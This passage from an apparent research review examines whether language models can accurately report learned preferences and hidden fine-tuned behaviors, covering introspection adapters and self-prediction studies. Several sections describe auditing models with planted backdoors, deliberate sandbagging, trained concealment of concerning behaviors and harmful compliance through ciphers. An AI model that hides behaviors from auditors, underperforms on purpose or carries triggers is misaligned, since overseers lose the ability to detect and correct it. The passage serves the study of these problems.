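| Age of building (0–50 years) | 60 | 10 | 12 | 40 | 48 |
| Utility | | | 28 | | 34 |

Prometheus picks hotel B even though it is farther out, noisier, older and worse reviewed than hotel A. The training example contains only the two descriptions and the answer "B", so the model has to infer from many such choices how much each attribute matters to Prometheus.

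For the self-report, the researchers open a new conversation, show the model two hotels and ask how heavily it weighted each attribute as Prometheus. The model can't infer the answer from its earlier choices because they are not in the conversation.

This gives three sets of five numbers for each character: the target importances p, the importances p̂ that best explain the model's choices (estimated by logistic regression), and the importances p̃ that the model reports. Atkinson and colleagues define

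decision performance = corr(p̂, p)

faithfulness = corr(p̂, p̃)

Faithfulness compares the report with what the model does, so a model that learned the wrong preferences could still score well.

A correlation over five numbers is very noisy, so the score for any one character is not informative. Suppose the model follows Prometheus's importances exactly but reports the common-sense values −60, 50, 100, −80 and −50. Its faithfulness for this character would be 0.58 by chance. Correlations between unrelated sets of five numbers have a standard deviation of about 0.5. Averaging over 100 characters reduces this to about 0.05, which makes the averages informative.

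### Training on accurate self-reports

After training on choices alone, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini reported how much each attribute mattered to them, and these reports had a correlation of about 0.5 with how much the attributes actually affected their choices. Plunkett and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on correct reports for half of the characters. The correlation for the other half rose to about 0.75, close to the highest figure they know of for people, 0.80.

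The training also made self-reports more accurate for 100 new characters whose preferences the models had never been taught, for example when choosing a cereal as Jean Valjean. The correlation between reported and actual importances rose from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o-mini. This is weaker evidence of self-knowledge because the model's general ideas about Valjean could guide both the choice and the report. The model may simply have become better at turning those ideas into numbers.

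The gain on held-out characters with random preferences is harder to explain that way. It fits a shared route to the report, at least for preferences of this kind. But Plunkett and colleagues didn't test whether the training helps with anything other than weighing attributes, and they leave open whether the models introspect at all.

Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, describe the main alternative, in which self-reports agree with choices without being coupled to them. Fine-tuning might store a fact such as "I care most about room size" separately from the process that chooses hotels, and the report could come from that fact alone. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, say the original experiment had strong controls against guessing from the input, but that stored self-knowledge could still explain its results.

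Training on self-reports can produce this kind of bypass. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained models to state the activation of a single neuron. The reports closely matched the neuron's natural activation on new text, but when the researchers replaced that activation with another value, the reports often didn't track the new value, especially for neurons in late layers. Including replaced values in training mostly fixed this, but the ability didn't extend to neurons or layers absent from training. Each model had apparently learned to read particular neurons rather than its activations in general. A rise in accuracy after report training is therefore weak evidence for a general reporting mechanism unless an intervention on the reported state also changes the report.

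### Accuracy that arrives late

Atkinson and colleagues avoided this problem by training only on choices. They trained LoRA adapters on Qwen3 models of five sizes, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and followed one 32B model closely. Between checkpoints 1000 and 3000, its decision performance rose only from 0.82 to 0.92, while its faithfulness rose from 0.25 to 0.83.

The researchers chose this model's training settings from 15 random combinations, using the average of decision performance and faithfulness. The result shows that accurate reports can emerge without report training, but not how often they do.

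In the comparison across sizes, every Qwen3 model reached a decision performance of about 0.9, but only the 32B model showed signs of accurate reporting after learning the new preferences. Before fine-tuning, all but the smallest model had reported better than chance, probably because common sense guided both their choices and their reports. After fine-tuning, the 4B and 8B models had negative faithfulness, meaning their reports tended to contradict their choices. Atkinson and colleagues have no firm explanation for this.

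They also trained two sizes of Google's Gemma 4. Of 15 runs, only some with the 31B model reached both a decision performance of at least 0.9 and a faithfulness of at least 0.8. The other runs that learned the choices well had a faithfulness of 0.3 or less. Size seems to matter in both families, but the delay does not appear in Gemma, where faithfulness either rose along with decision performance or stayed low.

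Kutsyk and Zieliński also found no long delay when they followed a model learning to answer in French after a trigger. Self-reports were nearly absent until the model had learned the behavior, then exceeded 50% once its backdoor score reached about 0.7. They tested only five checkpoints, so they could have missed a short delay. Naming one habit may also require less precise access than listing five numbers.

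The delay in Qwen3-32B also depends on how the model answers. When Atkinson and colleagues let it reason before answering, its reports stayed comparatively faithful throughout training. Perhaps the model can work through some hypothetical hotel choices and infer the importances from them. If so, the early checkpoint already contains the information, but the model needs extra steps to report it. They tested the effect of reasoning on a single training run.

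### Where the model stores the preferences

To locate the learned preferences, Atkinson and colleagues removed the adapter from successive layers of Qwen3-32B, starting from either end of its 64 layers, and measured how closely the choices and reports still matched the target importances. The match changed five or six layers earlier in the faithful checkpoint than in the unfaithful one, so the preferences seem to have moved to earlier layers during training. The faithful Gemma 31B adapter also stored its preferences in early layers.

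A preference may need to be available before the layers that put it into words. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) describes a similar difficulty with two-step factual questions, such as "Who is the mother of this song's performer?" Early layers identify the performer, and later layers look up the mother. If the model identifies the performer too late, it may already have passed the layers that hold the next fact. Copying activations from a later layer back into an earlier one often produced the right answer.

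For preferences, the better evidence comes from restricting which layers can learn them. With adapters on all 40 layers, Qwen3-14B learned the choices but couldn't report them accurately. With adapters on only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, its reports were much more accurate. To check that the improvement didn't come from having fewer trainable parameters, Atkinson and colleagues also tried adapters on only the last 20 layers. These have as many parameters as adapters on the first 20, but they gave a faithfulness of about zero.

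This suggests that the 14B model already had a usable route to the report. Training in the late layers may have let it learn the choices without using that route. The route would then belong to the original model, as Atkinson and colleagues propose when they refer to existing mechanisms for verbalization. Wang and colleagues similarly propose that fine-tuning pushes activations toward something that existing circuits use.

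Freezing the late layers may also help by protecting the circuits that produce the report. The negative scores of the 4B and 8B models suggest that training on choices can distort reports rather than just fail to inform them. Early storage and undamaged late layers could both contribute, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

### Comparing the weights behind choices and reports

If a model chooses and reports using the same stored preference, both tasks should depend on the same parts of its adapter. To test this, Atkinson and colleagues froze the two Qwen3-32B checkpoints as backbones and trained a rank-2 adapter on top of each, using the choices of one new character. The two adapters in a pair had the same character, training data and starting values, so only the backbone differed.

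Next, they estimated how much each part of the small adapter contributes to each task. They turned the adapter up from zero to full strength in K = 7 steps, measuring the gap between the model's predictions and those it makes with the adapter fully on. For one number that the adapter writes at one position in the text, the score is

a = (δ₁g₁ + δ₂g₂ + … + δ_K g_K) / K

where δₖ is the value the adapter writes at step k and gₖ is how much the gap would change per unit increase in it. A large negative score means that this part of the adapter does much to close the gap.

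Summing over positions gives one list of scores for choosing and another for reporting, and attribution similarity is the cosine similarity between them. It averaged 0.34 across 32 faithful adapters and 0.08 across 32 unfaithful ones, a difference of 0.26 (95% interval: 0.16 to 0.36).

In the layer-by-layer totals for the faithful adapters, both choosing and reporting depended most on layer 38. In the unfaithful adapters, reporting also depended most on layer 38, but choosing depended most on layer 49. This suggests that reports draw on the same region in both groups, but that the preferences that guide choices reach it only in the faithful group.

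These scores only approximate what would happen if part of the adapter were missing, so the researchers also removed parts directly. They ranked the adapter's weight matrices by importance for one task, kept the top k, set the rest to zero and tested the model on the other task. The share of the adapter's effect that survives is

recovered share = 1 − Dₖ / D₀

where Dₖ is the gap from the full adapter's predictions with k matrices active, and D₀ is the gap with none. If the gap is 2.0 with the adapter off and 0.5 with ten matrices on, those ten recover 75% of the effect. Faithful adapters needed 8 to 12 times fewer matrices than unfaithful ones to recover the same share.

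Even matrices chosen at random recovered more in the faithful adapters. Atkinson and colleagues see this as consistent with the two tasks sharing weights. It could also mean that the faithful adapters are more redundant, so almost any handful of matrices has much of the full effect. The advantage over random selection is therefore more informative than the total recovered.

A larger problem is that every faithful adapter uses the late backbone and every unfaithful one uses the early backbone. The late backbone's longer training could have raised attribution similarity for reasons unrelated to self-report. Atkinson and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing 100 characters within the early checkpoint, where self-reports are much more faithful for some characters than for others. Attribution similarity rose with faithfulness, but the correlation was only 0.197 (95% interval 0.006 to 0.375),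 which accounts for about 4% of the variation.

Noise explains some of this weakness, since each character's faithfulness is based on five numbers. Still, the comparison within a single backbone gives weak support, and the large effect comes from a comparison across different backbones.

Attribution similarity is also unreliable for judging individual adapters. The faithful scores have a standard deviation of 0.26, so if they are roughly normally distributed, about a sixth of them fall below the unfaithful average of 0.08. Some of these adapters may be what Atkinson and colleagues call correct confabulators, whose reports are accurate but don't depend on the process behind the choices.

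### Reports about characters the backbone never saw

The small adapters help test generality because neither backbone had seen their characters. Each adapter was trained for 24 steps on one character's choices, with no examples of self-report. On the late backbone, that was enough for the model to report the new preferences accurately. If every character needed its own link between choices and reports, the same 24 steps should have worked equally well, or equally badly, on both backbones. The late backbone seems to have a link between choices and reports that also works for new preferences.

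How reliably it does so is unclear, because Atkinson and colleagues kept a pair only if its late-backbone adapter had a faithfulness above 0.9 and its early-backbone adapter had a faithfulness below 0.3. Both adapters also had to make choices well and produce readable reports. The high accuracy of the 32 faithful adapters is therefore partly a result of this filter, and the researchers don't say how many candidates failed it.

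Luck alone is an unlikely explanation. Two unrelated sets of five numbers have a correlation above 0.9 only about 2% of the time, so it would take about 1,700 candidates for 32 to pass that part of the filter by chance. The route therefore probably works for some new characters, but that could be most of them or a minority.

Atkinson and colleagues repeated the attribution analysis on ten unfiltered, randomly selected pairs and found a difference in similarity of 0.21 (95% interval 0.09 to 0.33). The structural difference between the backbones is therefore not a product of the selection. However, they don't report faithfulness scores for these ten pairs, which would show how well the route generalizes.

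Even perfect accuracy on new characters would not settle whether the coupling between behavior and self-report is general across domains. Prometheus's taste in hotels and Jason Bourne's taste in vacuum cleaners have different content, but the model learns both from A-or-B choices and reports both as five numbers. If risk-taking and insecure code count as two domains, these tastes are closer to two examples from one domain. Someone who thinks the coupling is domain-specific could accept that consumer preferences share a mechanism and still expect code security to have its own.

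A good test of that view would be to train the same risk-taking or insecure-code adapter on each of the two backbones and compare the self-reports. More accurate reports on the late backbone would mean that training on consumer choices had helped the model report a very different trait, without the report training that introspection adapters receive.

### Preferences of a character and preferences of the model

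When a model says that Prometheus cares about room size, it may be reporting something it has learned about Prometheus. People can infer a friend's tastes from the friend's choices without introspecting. Although the prompt asks the model how it weighted the attributes "while making your decision", the model makes no decision in that conversation, and the instructions tell it to imagine being someone else.

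Plunkett and colleagues write in a summary post that they used characters partly because chat models are trained to deny having preferences of their own. They later ran similar experiments in which the model chose for itself and found similar results, but the post gives no figures. Atkinson and colleagues used only characters, so it is unknown whether a model's own preferences would show the same move to earlier layers.

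There is some evidence that models represent their own preferences and those of characters in overlapping ways. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) derived a preference direction from Gemma 3 27B's choices between tasks without a persona prompt. Adding the direction to one task and subtracting it from the other also controlled the model's choices under six persona prompts. On average, the model chose the steered task about 5% of the time under the strongest negative steering and about 95% of the time under the strongest positive steering.

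The direction also predicted what an "evil" persona would prefer, with a correlation of 0.24, even though that persona's preferences correlated at −0.15 with the default assistant's. It therefore tracks something about what the active persona favors, not just the default assistant's preferences. The overlap between personas is only partial, since directions derived from one persona remained biased toward that persona's preferences. Gilg and colleagues studied choices and didn't ask the personas to describe their preferences, so personas might share a basis for choosing but still arrive at their self-reports differently. This is plausible because the directions for taking risks and for reporting them were nearly orthogonal in models without preference training.

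## Adapters that make a model report many different behaviors

A model that accurately reports its new hotel preferences may have a reporting mechanism that works only for consumer preferences. Introspection adapters test more broadly whether different behaviors share a reporting mechanism, because researchers train them on many kinds of behavior.

### Diff Interpretation Tuning

*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, by Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), introduced the method as Diff Interpretation Tuning. They made 4,760 copies of a small model and fine-tuned each to bring up one topic, such as American basketball, whenever a message began with a secret code. They then trained a second adapter across 4,660 of the copies so that each would name its topic when asked "What topic were you trained on?"

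They tested this reporting adapter on the remaining 100 copies, whose topics were not in its training data. With Qwen3-4B as the base model, a judge model scored the answers at 4.76 out of 5 for similarity to the true topic, compared with 1.21 without the adapter. The adapter can't have memorized these answers, so it must have learned a general way to map a topic-specific change in the model to the topic's name.

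The researchers repeated the procedure with copies that had learned to write news stories about a single event. This time the reporting adapter had to produce the headline behind the stories. They also tested each adapter on the other kind of copy:

| Reporting adapter on Qwen3-4B | Score on hidden topics | Score on news headlines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.21 | 1.00 |
| Trained on hidden topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
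| Trained on news headlines | 1.22 | 4.22 |

The adapters transferred to new topics or headlines but not from one task to the other. This is weak evidence that behavior and self-report are linked separately for each task, because each adapter had trained on only one question and one kind of behavior, and its training didn't reward learning anything broader. The test also kept each adapter's original question, so the topic adapter had to name a topic for a news-writing copy of the model, and another model turned its answer into a headline. That conversion loses detail, though a correct topic would probably still have scored well above 1.25.

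Goel and colleagues also trained an adapter to report the secret code, but it failed on all 100 test copies of each of five models. They suggest that finding a trigger may be harder than finding a behavior, because the model would have to work backward from its trigger detector to an input that activates it. The topic-reporting adapter still named topics accurately when an invisible character replaced the code as the trigger, so it wasn't relying on the code's format.

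### Training across eight categories

Shenoy and colleagues used larger models, more varied behaviors and a second training stage, and they consider model size the most important of these changes. Their main experiments use Llama 3.3 70B. They built 682 fine-tuned copies in eight categories. The categories include quirks (mentioning tidal pools in any context), decision rules (always buying the cheapest home), backdoors, harmful roles and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming).

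Let M be the base model, Δᵢ the update that gives copy i its behavior, and A the introspection adapter. Training minimizes

L(A) = −average of log p(y | x; M, Δᵢ, A)

over the copies, the questions x and the correct descriptions y. In words, the adapter should make each copy's own description as probable as possible. M and Δᵢ stay frozen, so only A changes.

All the copies share A, so A can't just learn one description. Suppose there are two copies, one that mentions tidal pools and one that buys cheap homes, and both get the same question. If A ignored Δᵢ, it could at best give each description a probability of one half, for an average loss of log 2, or about 0.69, but if it used Δᵢ, it could bring the loss close to 0.

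The questions varied by category. Some asked what rules of thumb the model uses for a described task, which reveals part of the answer. For models from outside the training set, Shenoy and colleagues used a broad mix of questions.

The second stage aims to reduce invented behaviors, using a method called direct preference optimization. The researchers set aside 10% of the behaviors, collected the adapter's reports on them and had a judge score each report from 1 to 10. They paired a good report y⁺, which scored at least 7, with a report y⁻ that scored at least 2 points lower. Some pairs instead contrasted the true description with a description of an unrelated behavior. For each pair, the standard form of the loss is

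−log σ(β[log(p(y⁺)/p₀(y⁺)) − log(p(y⁻)/p₀(y⁻))])

where p₀ is a report's probability before this stage, σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β is a fixed positive constant. The loss falls when training raises the probability of the good report relative to the bad one.

### What one added vector can do

Shenoy and colleagues trained much smaller adapters on Qwen3-14B to find out how complex an adapter the reports require. A single constant vector, added at layer 20 of 40, raised the rate of correct reports to 2.38 times that of the model without an adapter. A rank-1 adapter on one layer performed 68.9% as well as the full adapter, which had rank 16 and covered every layer.

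The single vector is probably the best evidence for a shared component. It adds the same numbers to every copy, so it can't encode that one copy likes tidal pools and another likes cheap homes. That information has to come from each copy's own fine-tuning. The effect is modest in absolute terms. In a similar test, Qwen models without an adapter described their behaviors less than 10% of the time, so a 2.38-fold increase would still leave the rate below about 24%.

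Shenoy and colleagues suggest that the small adapters put the model into an "introspection mode". Their single-layer adapters worked better when placed in the middle layers than in the early ones, and worse again in later layers. The proposed reason is that an adapter has to act before the components that respond to it, with enough layers left to affect the answer. The earliest layers may be too early for a rank-1 adapter because its effect depends on the input, and those layers haven't yet computed the more abstract features it could use.

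They also used the logit lens on a copy of the model that adds a safety warning about hazards and protective gear to every sentence. The logit lens applies the model's final output step to activations from earlier layers to show which words those activations favor. Without an adapter, words related to the quirk appeared in intermediate layers but faded before the final layer. With a rank-1 adapter at layer 20, they appeared at more positions and lasted through the final layer.

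This example covers only one quirk, and the words may not have been part of a self-description. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces* found that narrow fine-tuning can leave traces of such words in a model's activations, even when the model reads unrelated text. The adapter could be amplifying those traces.

A shared vector also doesn't have to mean a shared route from trait to description. It could act on the model's readiness to report. Suppose the strength of each report is

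readiness × gain of the route × strength of the trait

and every trait has its own route. Raising a common readiness from 0.2 to 0.5 would then make every report 2.5 times as strong, even though the routes had nothing in common. The fading words fit this explanation too, because they would look the same if the model had a description available and suppressed it. The vector result therefore counts against accounts in which every part of the link is specific to a domain, but it is weaker evidence that different traits share a route.

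### Behaviors unlike those in training

AuditBench is a set of 56 models, each with one of 14 concerning behaviors, such as opposing AI regulation or subtly promoting Russia's interests. The models were also trained not to confess. With the introspection adapter attached, 50 of them described their behavior correctly at least once. This test is lenient, because each model answers many questions and needs only one match. In a stricter test, an AI investigator that could question the model made ten guesses about its behavior. One of the guesses was right in 59% of cases with the adapter and 53% with the next-best tool.

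Shenoy and colleagues also tested the adapter on nine models that comply with harmful requests written in a cipher, though its training had included no encrypted text. Another model condensed the models' answers into five guesses, and at least one guess was correct in 57.8% of runs. The correct guesses described uncritical compliance but not the cipher. In one list that counted as a success, the first guess was that the model discourages people from seeking emergency care, a behavior that the adapter often causes models to report falsely.

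Invented behaviors are a serious problem. On the unmodified base model, many of the adapter's reports describe behaviors from its training set that the base model doesn't have. For two sandbagging models from the UK AI Security Institute, 33.0% of responses reported some kind of deliberate underperformance, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models that don't sandbag. But the reports typically described a model that answers one subject incorrectly unless the user gives a password. The password and subject came from the adapter's training examples, so the adapter seems to have detected roughly the right kind of behavior and filled in a familiar description.

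The mix of training categories affects these guesses. Adding benign roles to the training set reduced the average rate of correct reports for one group of harmful AuditBench behaviors from 40.5% to 25.6%. Shenoy and colleagues suggest that the many examples of helpful models made the adapter less likely to predict harm.

More variety in training helped overall. For Qwen3-14B, the rate of correct reports on held-out behaviors from the training distribution rose from 20.5% with one training category to 64.4% with seven. Shenoy and colleagues take this as a sign that variety makes the adapter learn more general representations.

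Some of the increase may be due to coverage. Suppose the test always drew on all seven categories. An adapter that scored 64.4% on the one category it was trained on and zero on the rest would average 9.2%. To average 20.5%, it would need to score about 13% on the other six, which isn't far above the rate without an adapter. Training on one category would then transfer only weakly to the others, much as Goel and colleagues found.

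The AuditBench results for Qwen3-14B support the same conclusion. The share of responses with a correct report rose from 1.9% with one training category to 10.0% with five, and adding more categories didn't raise it further. This share isn't comparable with the 50 of 56 Llama models, which were counted if they gave at least one correct description. Still, a mechanism that could read any behavior should have done better than 10%.

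### The same adapter across seven hidden behaviors

Kutsyk and Zieliński tested the released Qwen3-14B introspection adapter more closely in July 2026. They asked each of seven models with hidden behaviors 100 general questions about itself, repeating every question five times. They counted a question as a success if any of the five answers described the behavior.

| Hidden behavior | Questions with a correct report |
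|---|---|
| Inserts French phrases when the prompt contains some French | 1.00 |
| Formats answers as a computer terminal session after a personal aside | 1.00 |
| Gives harmful advice after training on poisoned fish recipes | 0.37 |
| Brings up German nationalism after training on former German place names | 0.33 |
| States falsehoods after training on wrong trivia answers | 0.08 |
| Turns word-counting tasks into requests for cooperation | Near 0 |
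| Switches entirely to French after a trigger | 0.00 |

For the last two behaviors in the table, where the adapter failed, at least 99% of the answers described a behavior that the model didn't have.

The contrast between the two French behaviors is striking, but the perfect scores may partly reflect memorization. Kutsyk and Zieliński reconstructed the default data split from the released code and found both behaviors with perfect scores in the training set. They couldn't confirm that the released adapter used this split.

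They also retrained the model that inserts French phrases, using the same data but a larger, differently scaled LoRA adapter. The report rate fell from 1.00 to 0.10. The larger adapter had skipped the last layers, but including them didn't help. If both versions insert French equally well, the introspection adapter must be responding partly to how fine-tuning changed the weights, not only to what the model learned to do. The effect varied by behavior, though. For German nationalism, the report rate was 0.33 with the larger adapter and zero with the smaller one.

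### Separating the content from the way of reporting it

Kutsyk and Zieliński propose an alternative called SAR (Stabilized Adapter for self-Report), which trains a new reporting adapter for each model under investigation. Its training uses two directions at each of several layers:

v = mean(h on fine-tuning prompts) − mean(h on ordinary prompts)

s = mean(h while describing) − mean(h while enacting)

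The first direction, v, is specific to the model's behavior and comes from the fine-tuned model's activations just before it answers. The second, s, comes from the base model and is reused for every fine-tuned version. It is computed from 168 pairs of contrasting responses, such as an English reply that mentions a language and a reply written in that language. The pairs cover languages, formats and personas but leave out French, so s can't simply contain the answer for the French-switching model.

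The loss has three parts:

L = L_text + λ_A × mean of max(0, η − cos(h, v)) + λ_S × mean of max(0, τ − cos(h, s))

L_text is the ordinary prediction loss on self-report questions that don't mention any particular behavior. The second part pulls the activations toward v until their cosine with v reaches η, which is 0.2 in the main experiments. It adds 0.15 to the loss at a cosine of 0.05 and nothing at 0.2 or above. The third part does the same for s, with a separate threshold τ for each layer, to keep the model describing the behavior in English instead of performing it.

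Across the seven behaviors and a control model with no hidden behavior, SAR averaged a success rate of 0.66, compared with 0.39 for the introspection adapter, and never fell below 0.10. To see which parts matter, Kutsyk and Zieliński removed them one at a time for the model that switches to French:

| Version of SAR | Responses with a correct report in English | Responses in French |
|---|---|---|
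| Complete | 16.6% | 7 of 500 |
| Without the pull toward v | 4.8% | 1 of 500 |
| Without the pull toward s | 5.2% | 0 of 500 |
| Without L_text | 0% | 498 of 500 |
| With v rotated to a random direction | 0% | 0 of 500 |

Removing either direction cut correct reports by about 70%. Replacing v with a random direction eliminated them, perhaps because it pulled the activations toward something irrelevant. The rotation preserved the vectors' lengths and the angles between them across layers, so the direction itself must matter.

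The partial drops are less certain because the results vary a lot with small changes in the settings. Lowering η from 0.2 to 0.15 reduced correct reports to 1.8%, which is lower than with v removed altogether, while raising it to 0.3 increased them to 35.2%. The evidence that the pull toward s helps is stronger at η = 0.5, where correct reports were 30.6% with it and 1.4% without it.

SAR therefore divides the task into a part that specifies the behavior and a part that helps the model describe it. This resembles the shared-reporting account. But s has more to do with description in general than with self-knowledge, and it might help just as much if the model were describing another person who switches to French. SAR also trains the rest of the reporting adapter from scratch for each model, so its success doesn't show that a single reporting route can work for all the models.

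The other difficulty is that v comes from the fine-tuning prompts. For the model trained on fish recipes, it could represent fish as well as the habit of poisoning people. The evidence from training checkpoints partly addresses this, since accurate reports of the French habit appeared only once the model had learned it. The researchers also argue that SAR's reports go beyond the data. In the model trained on false trivia answers, a judge model classified 420 of 500 responses as correctly describing a general tendency toward falsehood. However, human raters accepted only about 30% of the judge's "broad" classifications across the settings they checked.

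Adding v while the model answered produced a correct report in English for only 8% of questions, compared with 89% for the trained adapter, even with a correction that kept the activations from falling too low along s. Steering with a risk vector, however, was enough to change Gemma's self-reports. Steering with v may have worked less well because the French-switching behavior depends on a trigger, or because v comes from averaging activations instead of training a vector to produce the behavior.

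### Reporting unintended changes in safety

In all of these experiments, researchers trained a chosen behavior into a model and then asked the model to describe it. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety by accident. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) studied such changes in 213 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 12B that other people had uploaded to the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

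The researchers gave each version 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories, and a judge scored its compliance from 1 to 5. The correct self-report depends on how much the average score changed from the base model's. A change of less than 0.08 counts as "largely unchanged", and larger changes count as "safer" or "riskier". They trained adapters to report these changes in nine categories, then tested them on the other four, which were financial harm, sexual content, copyright and politics.

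They also designed a new kind of adapter. At each layer, a standard introspection adapter computes its contribution from the layer's input. The new one, the Delta-Aware Introspection Adapter, receives the output h₀ of the base weights and the change Δh from fine-tuning as separate inputs. It computes

h = h₀ + B[A₀ norm(h₀); A_Δ norm(Δh)]

where norm rescales each vector, the semicolon joins the two results into one list, and training adjusts A₀, A_Δ and B. The table shows how often each method got the direction of change right for new models in new categories.

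| Method | Qwen3-14B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Always giving the most common training label | 48.4% | 51.0% |
| Classifier trained on the model's activations | 45.0% | 47.1% |
| Standard introspection adapter | 47.0% | 43.6% |
| Delta-Aware Introspection Adapter | 56.3% | 51.9% |

On accuracy, the standard adapter did no better than always giving the same answer, and the new design was clearly ahead only for Qwen. A constant answer can score well on accuracy when one label is common, and both adapters beat it on a score that weights the three labels equally. But the test set included only about a tenth of the 213 models, so small differences mean little.

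Both adapters did better in new categories when they had already trained on the same model. For Qwen, the standard adapter got 62.1% of these cases right, compared with 43.7% for the constant answer. But the adapter could be recognizing the model and repeating the answer it learned for it, rather than reading a new kind of change. A model that has become riskier about violence may well have become riskier about financial harm too.

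Yoshida and colleagues also looked for where the reports form. They took pairs of models that had changed in opposite directions, had each complete "I became slightly", and copied activations from one to the other. Copying the outputs of the frozen base weights in late MLP blocks had the largest effects. This fits the idea that reports pass through circuits the model already had. But almost any answer would leave a strong signal in the late layers just before the model gives it, so the result doesn't identify a circuit for self-description.

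### Self-description or decoding

An introspection adapter might help a model use its representations of itself, or it might translate the marks fine-tuning leaves in the model's activations. Singh and colleagues set two conditions that help distinguish these possibilities. The report must depend on internal states that nobody could infer from the input alone, and it must come from a representation *about* those states.

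Introspection adapters satisfy the first condition fairly well. When different models get the same question and each correctly gives a different answer, the differences can only come from their weights. The second condition is much harder. Singh and colleagues point out that a model classifying the sentiment of a review also reads its own activations, which nobody calls introspection.

Decoding alone can produce good descriptions. In *W2T*, Han, Neri and colleagues (2026) used a LoRA adapter's weights to predict its performance and attributes of its training data. *LoRAcles* describes models that take another model's adapter weights as input and answer questions about them, with state-of-the-art results on AuditBench. One of these models, *LoRAcle*, never runs the fine-tuned model, according to its model card. None of these cases involves self-report, because the model that answers isn't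 the one with the behavior.

Running the fine-tuned model can still help. Swadha, Shekar and colleagues (2026), in *From LoRA to Language*, tried to recover written instructions that adapters had learned. They attached a small writing adapter to the running model, and it recovered 39% to 44% of the key instructions, about twice as many as the best method that used only the weights. It recovered less than 2% when the wrong instruction adapter was attached.

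However, these results come mostly from adapters whose training had stored the instruction text. When training had taught only the resulting behavior, the trained writers recovered 1% to 2% of the instructions. That case is closer to behavioral self-awareness. Introspection adapters do much better here, perhaps because one sentence can describe most of their target behaviors, while an instruction document may be thousands of words long.

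The Delta-Aware Introspection Adapter looks especially like a decoder. It feeds Δh into a learned transformation without also adding it to the layer's output, so the model no longer performs the computation that produced the behavior. When Yoshida and colleagues added Δh back to the output, the reports didn't improve.

One experiment suggests that introspection adapters can decode more than recent changes to a model. Shenoy and colleagues used two AuditBench models, each of which already had a concerning behavior, as base models. They added other behaviors to copies of these models and trained adapters to make the copies report them. When they then questioned the base models with the adapters, 8% and 10% of the reports described the original behavior, which the models had never reported without an adapter. The rates were 22% and 26% when later fine-tuning introduced the behavior.

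An adapter that only detected differences from its base model should have missed these behaviors. But the adapters also report behaviors the model doesn't have, and the judge accepts any report of the same general type. Interpreting the result requires knowing how often an adapter trained in the same way attributes these behaviors to a base model without them. If that rate were also near 10%, the result would provide no evidence about self-knowledge.

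The shared-reporting account could still be right even if all of this is decoding, provided that the decoder was already in the original model. A full rank-16 adapter has tens of millions of trainable parameters, enough to form a decoder of its own. The single vector in Qwen3-14B has only 5,120 and is the same for every behavior, so most of the mechanism that turns a trait into words must already have been in the original model.

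## Whether learning to predict oneself carries over to new behaviors

Introspection adapters learn from many fine-tuned copies of a model. A simpler experiment is to train a single model to predict some of its own behavior, then test it on behavior left out of training. The skill should carry over if one self-model underlies every self-report. If each kind of behavior is instead linked to self-report separately, training should help only with the kinds it covered.

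### The claim of privileged access

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) ran this experiment on GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 70B. One question gives the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji" and asks for the second character of the country the model would name next. If the model continues the list with "Togo" in a separate conversation, the correct prediction is "o". The model has to answer without writing out any reasoning.

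Accuracy on new datasets rose from 32.6% to 49.4% for GPT-4o and from 26.4% to 48.5% for Llama after training on 30,000 such examples. These datasets tested only properties the models had already been trained to predict. For example, a model that had learned to predict the second character of its Wikipedia completions might be asked the same question about lists of animals.

Binder and colleagues trained GPT-4o on the same number of examples of Llama's behavior to test whether another model could predict Llama as well as Llama predicts itself. GPT-4o predicted Llama with 31.8% accuracy, compared with Llama's own 48.5%. Llama was also worse at predicting GPT-4o (36.6%) than GPT-4o was at predicting itself (49.4%). Because each model predicted itself better than the other model did, the advantage can't come from one model being more capable. They conclude that the models have privileged access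 to facts about themselves, which another model can't work out from the same training data.

Another experiment changed GPT-4o's behavior after its self-prediction training by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On held-out prompts where its answer changed, its predictions matched the new behavior 35.4% of the time and the old behavior 21.7%. The clearest case was a yes-or-no question about the answer's ethical stance, where 76% of predictions matched the new behavior, compared with 50% expected by chance.

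The advantage might not require Llama to represent itself as a particular system. If Llama predicts any system's answer by working out its own, it would predict itself better than it predicts GPT-4o, because GPT-4o's answers are less like its own. A near-copy of Llama whose answers differ only slightly would be a better control than GPT-4o.

Self-simulation, the mechanism that Binder and colleagues propose, is compatible with this explanation. In self-simulation, the model internally computes its answer to the quoted prompt and then extracts the requested property. That would explain why the trained models couldn't predict the sentiment of a movie review they would write, since a model can't compute a whole review in one pass through the network. The training also didn't consistently improve other kinds of self-knowledge. GPT-4o was slightly better (76.5%) than Llama itself (74.5%) at predicting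 whether Llama would change its answer after a user challenged it.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that a process should count as introspection only if it is more reliable than any process an outsider could use with the same or less computation. They asked four models to write a sentence and judge whether their temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks words, was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after writing a "crazy" sentence and "low" after a "factual" one, and they judged their own temperature no better than other models did. However, all of these judgments were at chance level, and temperature is applied to the network's output scores after the network has computed them, so it may be a poor choice of fact for testing what a model knows about itself.

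Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, did find an own-model advantage across four tasks, without any self-prediction training. They compared each model with the average of other models, so similarity could explain this result too. The models' scores also varied by task. Llama 3.3 70B was the best at predicting a particular word of its own answer (60.4%) and its decisions in ethical dilemmas (70.3%), but it scored only 42.2% at recognizing which of five paraphrased questions had produced its response, compared with 60.7% for Grok 4.1 Fast. The tasks need different skills besides self-knowledge, so this variation is only mild evidence against a general self-model.

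### Predicting ordinary dispositions

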